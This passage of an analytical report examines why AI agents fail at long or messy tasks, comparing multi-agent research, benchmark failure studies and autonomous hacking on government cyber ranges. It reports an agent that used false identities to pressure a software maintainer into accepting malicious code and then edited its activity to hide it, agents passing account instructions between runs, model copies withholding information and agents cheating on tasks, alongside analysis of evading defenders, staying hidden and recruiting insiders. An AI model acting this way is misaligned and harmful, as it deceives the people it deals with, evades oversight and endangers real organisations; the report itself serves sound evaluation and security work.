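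The agents working on the problem sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, so they probably did most of their work separately. OpenAI reported no comparison with 10,000 agents that could not talk to each other, so it is hard to tell how much the messages helped.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison on the smaller task of finding software flaws. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens and searched code that the independent agents were not told to examine. On the same code, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Communication may add little when a problem splits easily into separate parts.

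People also coordinated some of the work on the proof. OpenAI's staff gave each group of agents a different version of the problem. After a smaller team of nearly 100 solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The effort cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

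Shared aims probably helped, since no agent had a reason to bargain or refuse. They cannot be the whole explanation, because o3's copies also had a shared goal and still withheld information. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 copies of a model spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Many of the changes Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed were never added to the shared program, often because they conflicted with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by having each agent keep largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still combined most of their changes. Every game was bad, even when the agents coordinated well, and Anthropic partly blames the models' poor taste.

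Mathematicians and computers can check a proof, but there is no quick test for whether people will enjoy a game. The formal check came too late to guide the search, because GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the finished argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. During the search, though, the agents could run code and examine each other's reasoning. A correct intermediate result also stays correct whichever agent found it, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Checkable work therefore probably helped even without a formal check, but a much stronger model probably helped too.

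If the whole team counts as one actor, the proof scores 0 for parties on the five-part scale, and it also scores 0 for persistent state and recoverability. Its success is good evidence that many agents can work together on a problem with this structure, but much weaker evidence that the same model could get a landlord, a builder and an inspector to agree on a restaurant kitchen.

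## Does task structure explain failures better than task length or missing knowledge?

Agents do badly in simulated businesses and in some kinds of teamwork, but late feedback and the involvement of other parties may not be the cause, because those tasks also tend to be long and some require knowledge the agent lacks. The evidence so far supports a weaker premise than the forecast requires. Structure probably matters, but length predicts failure better than structure does on software tasks, and agents can also fail for reasons that have little to do with coordination, such as misjudging where to click on a screen.

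### Tidy tasks and slightly messy ones

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR tested the effect of structure on METR's own tasks. They counted how many of the 16 messiness factors applied to each task, then compared agents' success with what the task's length predicted. Agents did worse than predicted on messier tasks, with success rates about 8 percentage points lower for each additional factor. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

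Task length explained much more of the variation in average success, about 80% across the full set of tasks, which take people from one second to many hours. That figure is high partly because the set includes very short tasks that nearly every recent model passes.

Agents also improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group. If this held for all messy work, task structure would only delay agents, perhaps only briefly. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving an agent's time horizon would set it back by about seven months at the rate agents were then improving.

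But METR's tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They were therefore comparing tidy tasks with slightly messy ones, which gives limited evidence about how agents perform on much messier work.

The 8-point estimate can't be extended to tasks with much higher scores. A task that scored 12 would be almost 9 points above the average, so a linear relationship would lower an agent's success rate by more than 70 percentage points. Many agents' success rates are already lower than that, so the relationship can't stay linear, and we can't tell from METR's data where it changes. The tasks also involved no other autonomous agents. The equal progress on both groups is therefore very weak evidence about work like planning a wedding.

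In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR should have made the results for the messier half of tasks its main finding, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. But those tasks were also longer, so the 30% figure reflects both length and messiness. The 8-point estimate accounts for length, so it is a better guide to the effect of messiness.

### About 25 factors and no clear pattern

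Agents do much better at some tasks than at others that take people equally long. A popular theory is that they do best at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In June 2026, a researcher used METR's data to test in more detail whether these or any other simple properties of a task could predict agents' unexpected successes and failures.

The researcher put GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to grade the task on about 25 yes-or-no factors. These included whether the agent could check its exact score without limit, whether it could easily recover from any mistake, whether it got useful error messages as well as a score, and whether several experts could share the work.

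The next step was to measure how much harder each task was than its length suggested. For task $i$, this is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\hat{p}_{im} - p_{im}\right),$$

where $p_{im}$ is model $m$'s actual success rate and $\hat{p}_{im}$ is the rate that its time-horizon curve predicts. If the curves predicted 70% on average and the models managed 40%, $d_i$ would be 0.3. Two of the four models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6).

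Almost none of the factors tested predicted $d_i$. Before analysing the full set of tasks, the researcher named three combinations of factors as the most promising, including one for tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. In a wider set of factors, also chosen in advance, only one had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Tasks were easier if the agent could solve them by combining approaches it already knew, but this result only just reached significance, and on only one of three measures.

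This counts against the forecast's premise, because ease of checking is close to feedback density and ease of resetting is close to recoverability. If these mattered a great deal, they should have had some detectable effect.

The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and mainly blames the data and the method for the null result. The main limitation was that every task was software work that a computer could grade automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The analysis could therefore compare tasks that are very easy to check with tasks that are slightly harder to check, but not with tasks whose results can't be checked for a year.

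Other problems could also have hidden a real effect. The researcher spot-checked only some of GPT-5.4's grades, and a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of a property like recoverability. METR gives cheating agents a score of zero, even if they could have solved the task honestly. Errors in the human completion times also directly cause errors in $d_i$.

None of the factors measured how many parties a task involved or how long the agent had to wait for feedback, which are the two structural attributes that matter most to the forecast. The null result is therefore some evidence against two of the other three attributes, at least within software, but doesn't bear on these two.

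It is also unclear why METR's messiness score predicted failure in 2025 when these factors did not. A sum of 16 factors can reveal a tendency that is too weak to detect in any one of them. METR also used human labels, and newer models may have overcome some of the difficulties on its list.

Repeating the analysis with the latest models might not help much, because they solve most of METR's tasks and leave few failures to explain. METR excludes models with a time horizon above 16 hours when it fits trends, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents.

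### When length is really missing knowledge

Measured task length depends partly on who does the task, because people unfamiliar with its context take longer. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors and three AI models real repair jobs from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a staff member less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The models, which date from 2024, failed all of about 30 attempts at this job.

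The agents' results fitted the contractors' times but not the staff's. This suggests that the agents were like capable newcomers, and that some of what METR measures as task length reflects missing knowledge. But contractors often had to ask what a tool or a statistical method was, while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project, much of which nobody had written down for them.

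The length of an agent's run explains failures even less well than the time a human would take on the task, which doesn't depend on the agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a run may be long because the agent is failing.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

Researchers can also read the records of failed runs to work out what went wrong. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) did this for agents that operate an ordinary computer. Its 108 tasks include filing an expense claim and ordering supplies, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, although it earned 54.8% of the available credit for partial progress.

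The benchmark's team identified five recurring kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | An agent kept to an old purchasing rule after a chat message had changed it |
| Acting too late | A pop-up window moved between the screenshot and the click |
| Lack of domain knowledge | An agent built a plausible 3D model of a bracket from a drawing, but the geometry was wrong |
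| Not checking the result | An agent submitted an expense claim with wrong fields and missing documents |
| Forgetting | An agent lost details of the claim as it moved between programs |

Missing knowledge is therefore one of the five, but the list does not show how often it caused a failure. The bracket error could also be a case of losing track, since the agent read the dimensions correctly but then failed to keep them matched to the right parts.

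A second analysis separates the causes of failure better. The team marked ten kinds of challenge in the tasks, then checked whether three of the models had reached each one and failed because of it. Checking whether a model reached a challenge matters because if an agent gives up on the first page of a form, we can't tell how it would have handled a conflict on the last page. The models did worst where they had to infer unstated facts, track many items, reconcile conflicting sources or notice that the situation had changed. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

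These weaknesses fit the idea that agents struggle with persistent state. However, only ten tasks had a situation that changed partway through, and only six required the agent to ask the user something, so the results provide little evidence about how agents deal with other parties.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, deliberately varied task length, either by adding necessary steps in the middle of a task or by joining several separate tasks. Each harder set kept the tasks from the easier one and added longer ones, so that the kind of work stayed roughly the same. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mostly by 2025 models, on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

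Success held up at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came almost immediately for web and robot tasks but later for operating system and database tasks. The same number of extensions therefore reduced success much more in some settings than in others, which length alone can't explain.

An agent that solves 70% of single tasks would complete five independent ones in a row only 17% of the time, even if it forgot nothing. So the drop doesn't prove that agents lose track of the situation, either.

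Wang and colleagues had a language model sort agents' failures into seven categories by cause. About 72.5% fell into four categories that concern the run itself, which were poor planning, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and the build-up of earlier errors. The other 27.5% involved false assumptions, forgotten instructions or the limits of the agent's memory. On 40 runs, the language model's agreement with one human expert scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts agreed less with each other, at 0.61.

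None of the study's seven categories covered missing domain knowledge, so it could not have found that ignorance was the main cause. For example, if an agent didn't know that a company counts customers as lost after three months without an order, and used a different definition, the study would record a misunderstood instruction. The results are useful evidence about which kinds of mistake accompany long tasks, but not about whether the agent knew enough to avoid them.

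*TERMINALWORLD* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found more signs of missing knowledge. Its 1,530 tasks come from public recordings of people typing commands, and it tested eight models on 200 of them. The task structure is easy because one agent does each task alone in a disposable copy of a computer system, yet the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved only 62.5%.

In 55.3% of the failed runs, the agent never used a specialist tool that appeared in the known solution. One agent spent 56 rounds trying to build an unusual type of document file byte by byte, although two installed programs could have made it. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up what they didn't know.

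But an agent can skip a tool it knows about. Successful agents also solved tasks in their own ways, and their commands typically overlapped with the human solution by only about 21%. The 55.3% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of successful runs that skipped the same tools. Some agents may also have known about the programs but failed to think of them, which is closer to the "knowing-doing gap" than to ignorance.

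Missing knowledge therefore seems to matter more for unusual technical tools than for office work, where agents more often had the information but lost it or failed to act on it. The evidence doesn't show exactly what share of failures each cause explains.

### Computer use, driving and coffee

If task structure were the main cause of failures, agents would have shorter time horizons in domains with harder structures. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) allows a rough check. METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software.

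| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Length barely affected success | Not meaningful |

The result for computer use doesn't fit the structural explanation. The benchmark tasks were short, one agent did them alone, and a failed attempt had almost no consequences. They would score low on the five-part scale, yet agents were far worse at them than at software tasks. METR suggests that poor tools or perception may be responsible, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused about 75% of the failures examined for one benchmark. But this may not explain the results on the other benchmark, where agents could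 read web pages directly as text.

Self-driving fits the task-structure explanation somewhat better. A driver gets quick feedback but has to react to other drivers and can't undo a crash. The slow progress could therefore reflect task structure, although driving also requires good perception and very high reliability. In a January 2026 note, METR reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes, even though making coffee rarely requires negotiation.

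METR describes each of these estimates as noisy. It had only overall scores for the screen-based benchmark, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, and benchmark makers may choose fields where progress is likely.

*OSWORLD 2.0* provides newer evidence on computer use. By mid-2026, the best agents completed more than 80% of the tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, which take people about two minutes. But on the new tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only 20% to 24% of the time, which suggests a time horizon below 45 minutes. METR had already estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The time horizon for software may therefore still be at least 16 times as long as the one for computer use, though the comparison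 is rough because the two tests define success differently and METR's estimate was very uncertain.

Task length also explains failures less well here. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Of those that take people more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly to general computer use.

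### Rival explanations

Poor visual perception can explain much of agents' difficulty with screens, but it explains little of their difficulty with tasks done in text. The simulated wholesaler in SMB Bench, for example, required no clicking, yet most models did worse than a simple buying rule.

Agents may instead do well on whatever resembles their training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used from its main collection. Eleven groups contained tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained tasks that were public themselves. A model trained on the answers would do unexpectedly well on those tasks, whatever their structure. Witkin did not show that this happened, but it could distort both METR's messiness analysis and the null result.

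*TERMINALWORLD* provides weak support for the same idea. About 91% of the commands in its solutions never appear in Terminal-Bench, a well-known benchmark of similar work, and models' scores on the two correlated at only 0.20. GPT-5.5 scored about 83% on Terminal-Bench but 53.5% on TERMINALWORLD. But the correlation is based on only eight models, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

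A third possible explanation is that agents struggle to come up with new ideas. It is the only explanation that the June 2026 analysis supported, and only slightly. It might explain failures in research, but not failures in filing an expense claim, which requires no originality. Agents can also find important new ideas in some circumstances, as the proof about the equations of fluid motion showed.

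The software around the model may also limit how long a task an agent can complete. *The Horizon Gap* argues that it often does, and that the same model manages longer tasks in better software. Chu and colleagues found a smaller effect. When they ran Claude Opus 4.7 in four different agent programs, it solved between 57% and 65% of the tasks it could start, while the cost per solved task varied eightfold. Better software probably helps, but it didn't fix most of the failures.

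Commercial effort is the hardest explanation to separate from task structure. Companies have strong reasons to train agents to write software, and software is easy to check. METR notes that developers can turn anything a computer can grade into a training environment. Agents might therefore be good at checkable tasks because checking helps them during the task, because companies have trained them on many similar tasks, or both. METR faced this problem when agents did better on MirrorCode, another of its software benchmarks, than on its main set. It suggested that MirrorCode's precise, checkable instructions might be responsible, or that companies were already training on similar tasks.

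If late feedback makes a task hard to carry out, agents will struggle with it until they get better at planning and keeping track of events. If late feedback mainly discourages companies from training agents on such tasks, a company or government willing to pay for realistic practice could change which dangerous tasks agents manage first.

### An experiment to separate them

A good experiment would change one feature of a task at a time. Suppose an agent has to get 50 chairs to a theatre in a simulated town. The researchers could vary four things independently:

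- The agent learns about a wrong order the next morning or three weeks later, with other decisions in between.
- The agent controls the warehouse itself or has to deal with a supplier that has other customers.
- The job takes a skilled person one hour or four.
- The agent receives a complete manual on the town's businesses or has to work without one.

The town's rules would be invented, so that no model could have seen them in training. All the information would be text, which removes the problem of perception. Ordinary methods would be enough to solve every version, so a model would not need new ideas.

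The four choices make 16 versions. If the researchers spread 800 runs evenly across them, each choice would have 400 runs per option, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% success. They would also need many different jobs besides chairs, because repeated runs of the same job are not independent.

If missing knowledge were the main problem, the manual would remove most failures caused by late feedback and the supplier. If task structure were the main problem, those failures would remain even with the manual and human time held constant. If only length mattered, agents would do worse on the four-hour jobs, and the other changes would make little difference.

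The researchers would have to time people on every version, because a change can affect people and agents differently. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of reports. They gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had used a slightly wrong name for the report, and o1 often searched for that name, found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

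Testing the role of commercial effort would also require training. The researchers could train one copy of an open model on the versions with quick feedback and another on the versions with late feedback, using the same number of attempts, and then test both on new jobs of each kind. If the second copy handled late feedback about as well as the first handled quick feedback, lack of practice would probably explain why today's agents struggle with late feedback. SMB Bench trained a model on delayed effects, but without a matching set of tasks with quick feedback.

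## Why did autonomous hacking arrive early, and which cyber operations remain hard?

Nobody has run that experiment, but cyberattack provides a rough test of whether persistent state is a serious obstacle on its own. Breaking into a computer network can take an expert days, and each step depends on what the earlier steps achieved, but the attacker usually learns quickly whether a step has worked. Agents improved fast at this work, which suggests that persistent state alone does not hold them back much. An agent first completed an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network in April 2026, and by that November agents were breaking into a much better protected one on every completed attempt.

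### Three simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds cyber ranges where an agent must plan and carry out a whole attack alone. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

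Mythos Preview failed at a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

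A small gain in reliability at each step could explain a jump of this size. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, an agent that completed each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that completed each step 98.4% of the time would finish 60%.

AISI had deliberately left a weak route through both of these ranges, but it left none in its next major range, Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI spent five months on the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

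| Range | Type of network | Results published | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weak defences | April and May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Research company, stronger defences, no planted route | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

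GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost \$168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and \$429. Twelve successes in twelve runs would still be plausible if the true success rate were about 78%, which would also be very high for a network with no planted weakness.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. A configuration error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, close to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower likewise begin with the attacker already inside the network, so the three ranges are better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test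 these two abilities separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further differences from a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching for and responding to intruders. It was small and had no cloud services or real users, and the agents had one narrow goal. Its small size gave them fewer ways in but also less to navigate, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget or better software around the model might improve it.

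The agents formed hypotheses about how the defended systems worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. So a shortage of new ideas, one of the rival explanations for agents' failures elsewhere, doesn't seem to have held the best models back here.

### Attacks on real software and devices

A simulated network may contain mistakes that no real company would make. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, partly avoids this problem by using current commercial software and hardware. Its FrontierCyber test gives an agent a security goal, with no planted flaw and no set route. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also ran one set of tests with long attack scenarios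 and another with short, separate tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading defences | 51% | 52% |

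GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile device. But it solved none of the Elite challenges, and Irregular concludes that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Irregular assigned the tiers by predicting how hard each challenge would be. Those predictions were only roughly right, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

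AISI also describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and the same model broke into it every time. The two results may be compatible, because an agent in a network can combine what it learns from several systems. It may not be able to do this against a single, very well protected product.

### Why a long chain of steps did not stop them

The Last Ones is long, but it scores only 2 out of 10 on the five attributes, which makes it an easy task. It scores 0 for parties because nobody else needs to act, and 2 for persistent state because what the agent can reach next depends on what it has already gained. Feedback delay and density both score 0, since most actions quickly produce a specific sign of success or failure. Recoverability scores 0 because a failed attempt uses up only computing time. Zero Energy might score 3, because without a planted route an agent can spend hours researching an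 idea before it learns whether the idea will work.

The ranges therefore score high on state and low on nearly everything else, and agents learned to complete them within months. This suggests that persistent state alone is a weak barrier. An agent that has lost track of a computer network can usually inspect it again. The agent running the simulated wholesaler, by contrast, could not look up how much of a sold-out product customers had wanted.

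An agent can also deal with the other machines in a network more easily than with a florist or a landlord, who may favor other customers or take offense at repeated questions. A server will often give the same response to the same request a hundred times, so an agent that misunderstands the first response can send the request again.

One objection is that persistent state did hold agents back, but only briefly. In June 2026, Liu, Dai and colleagues (*AgentCyberRange*, 2026) tested six AI systems on networks with 156 internal machines in total. The best system, which ran GPT-5.5, solved 31.7% of the tasks that began with a foothold in the network. It solved 46.3% when given more specific information about the network and its weaknesses. Missing knowledge therefore explained some of the failures, but even with this information the system failed more than half of the tasks, often because it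 could not complete a chain of steps. Few of these tasks required anyone's cooperation, so the problem may well have been the length of the chain or the need to keep track of earlier results.

If so, the barrier is weak, because newer models largely overcame it within a few months. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Irregular's long scenarios and solved nine of the ten at least once.

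The score for persistent state is also debatable. A stricter scorer might give it a 1, because an agent on a range can often undo or work around the effects of an earlier choice. The ranges would then show only that removable limits are a weak barrier, and would be poor evidence about commitments like a ten-year lease.

### Training on code as the rival explanation

AI companies train their models heavily on software, and hacking requires many of the same skills. Agents might therefore be good at hacking because they are good programmers, whatever the structure of the task.

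The rates of progress fit this explanation. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. From METR's results, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later far exceeded AISI's cyber trend, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its own index of cyber ability. It is unclear whether this was a single jump or the start of faster progress.

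An experiment by the security company XBOW helps separate the effect of practice from that of feedback. XBOW tested Mythos Preview on finding flaws, sometimes without the program's source code and sometimes without a running copy of the program. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that removing the running copy hurt performance more than removing the source code, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code. The model had the same training in both conditions, so a shortage of practice on code cannot explain the difference. Without a running program to test its ideas on, an agent has to rely on its own judgement of the code.

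Irregular's results for evasion are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Evading defences also requires technical skill, but GPT-6 Astra was no better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it improved on nearly everything else. This would be explained if an opponent made the task harder to learn. But Irregular used only 22 short tasks across all three categories, and neither model had much room to improve in the other two. AI companies may also avoid training their models to evade defences.

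Practice and feedback probably both helped autonomous hacking arrive early. Feedback alone doesn't explain why agents struggle with simple websites, and practice on code alone doesn't explain why agents did worse without the running program than without the source code. Researchers could better separate the two effects on a cyber range by withholding the result of each important step for several days.

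### Incidents outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had succeeded against a few of them. AI agents did roughly 80% to 90% of the work, but people chose the targets and made the main decisions, so the campaign was only partly autonomous.

AI models also played a part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI stated that Astra, the then-unreleased model that later solved Zero Energy, was not involved, so the intrusion did not require it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic methods.

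AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an AISI test of 122 runs in which agents had internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped all the runs within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

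This attack failed at the step that depended on another person's consent, which fits the forecast. But it is a single case, and a human attacker might have failed too. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and by a narrow margin. The agent may also have believed that the people were part of the test. Agents in separate runs did help each other. One left public messages with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

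Criminal use has grown more slowly than the test results might suggest. In early November 2026, software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), but their agents were fast, thorough, cheap and quick to learn from failure. One would expect these advantages where an attacker can try something, see the result and try again.

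### Models that anyone can download

Some of these attackers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards. The time open models take to match the best closed ones therefore affects how soon many more people can use an ability that agents already have.

AISI measured this delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the longer ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured delays of 6 to 10 months for the open models of 2025.

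The larger gap on long attacks might mean that open models are worse at keeping a plan going, or that they lack the skill for one particular step. AISI could not tell which. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled, which is consistent with a single hard step. AISI considers the comparison on long attacks weaker because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

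Open models have improved since then. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses a joint British and American assessment from July, concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. If open models also trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by four to seven months, one would match it between about March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent large jumps.

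Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. A full-length attempt at a range cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated \$46 with GLM-5.2 and just over \$1 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these prices, an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can afford many failed attempts.

### The slower operations

After breaking into a network, an attacker may have to stay hidden for months, outmanoeuvre defenders trying to remove it, win over an employee or cause damage that the victim cannot quickly repair. The structure of these operations makes them much harder than the cyber ranges.

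| Operation | Parties | State | Delay | Density | Recoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Zero Energy | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Recruiting an insider | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Causing lasting disruption across a region | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Staying hidden for months in one chosen, actively defended network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

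These scores are rough judgements, assigned after AISI had published the range results. They show why the ranges are a poor guide to the last three operations, but they don't prove that agents would fail at them.

**Staying hidden** is hard partly because an attacker who sees no reaction can't tell whether the defenders have missed the intrusion or are quietly watching it. The attacker may get no feedback for months and then lose all access. The risk of being caught also accumulates. If an agent had a 10% chance of being caught each day, it would get through a 15-hour operation unnoticed about 94% of the time but would have almost no chance of staying hidden for six months. Even at 1% a day, it would last six months only about 16% of the time.

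No published result from AISI's ranges or Irregular's tests covers a stay of that length. GPT-6 Astra's 52% on evasion comes from short tasks. The NCSC says AI-driven attacks are noisy and easy to detect for now, but this may reflect a lack of incentive more than a lack of ability. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, for example, do not penalise an agent for setting off an alarm. The NCSC expects that attack software could become quieter if its makers prioritise stealth.

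Many harmful operations don't require months of secrecy. If defenders take two days to react, an agent that copies a company's data within a day can succeed even if it is noisy. The need for stealth therefore limits long-term espionage much more than it limits quick theft.

**Facing active defenders.** A defender who notices an attack can change passwords, disconnect machines or set a trap, so what the attacker knows about the network may become wrong during the attack. Some of Liu and colleagues' networks included decoys and automatic defences, and a few were meant to react to suspicious behaviour. The agents sometimes got past the defences, but they also set off decoys and left warning signs. They used models from before June 2026. AISI has not yet published results for newer models against a live security team, but it says it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

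Coordination can also slow defenders. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, and quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems". A security team that wants to disconnect a suspicious server may first need permission from the department whose customers depend on it. If an agent can finish its attack while the team and the department are still talking, defenders may not make the attack much harder.

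**Recruiting insiders** depends on employees who have their own aims and may refuse, report the approach or pretend to cooperate. Zero Energy had no real users, so it could not test recruitment. AISI's incident is the closest real case, but the agent tried to deceive a stranger, which is easier than keeping someone's cooperation for months. In OptionWorld, the test of personal assistants, tasks that depended on another person's agreement were especially likely to fail late, even though they required no secrecy.

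An agent could partly make up for a low success rate by approaching many people. If one person in a thousand agreed to help, 3,000 independent approaches would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one. But approaches to employees of the same company are not independent, because if one employee reported the agent, the security team could warn the rest. The method would therefore work better for an attacker that would accept help at any of a thousand companies than for one that needs access to a particular laboratory.

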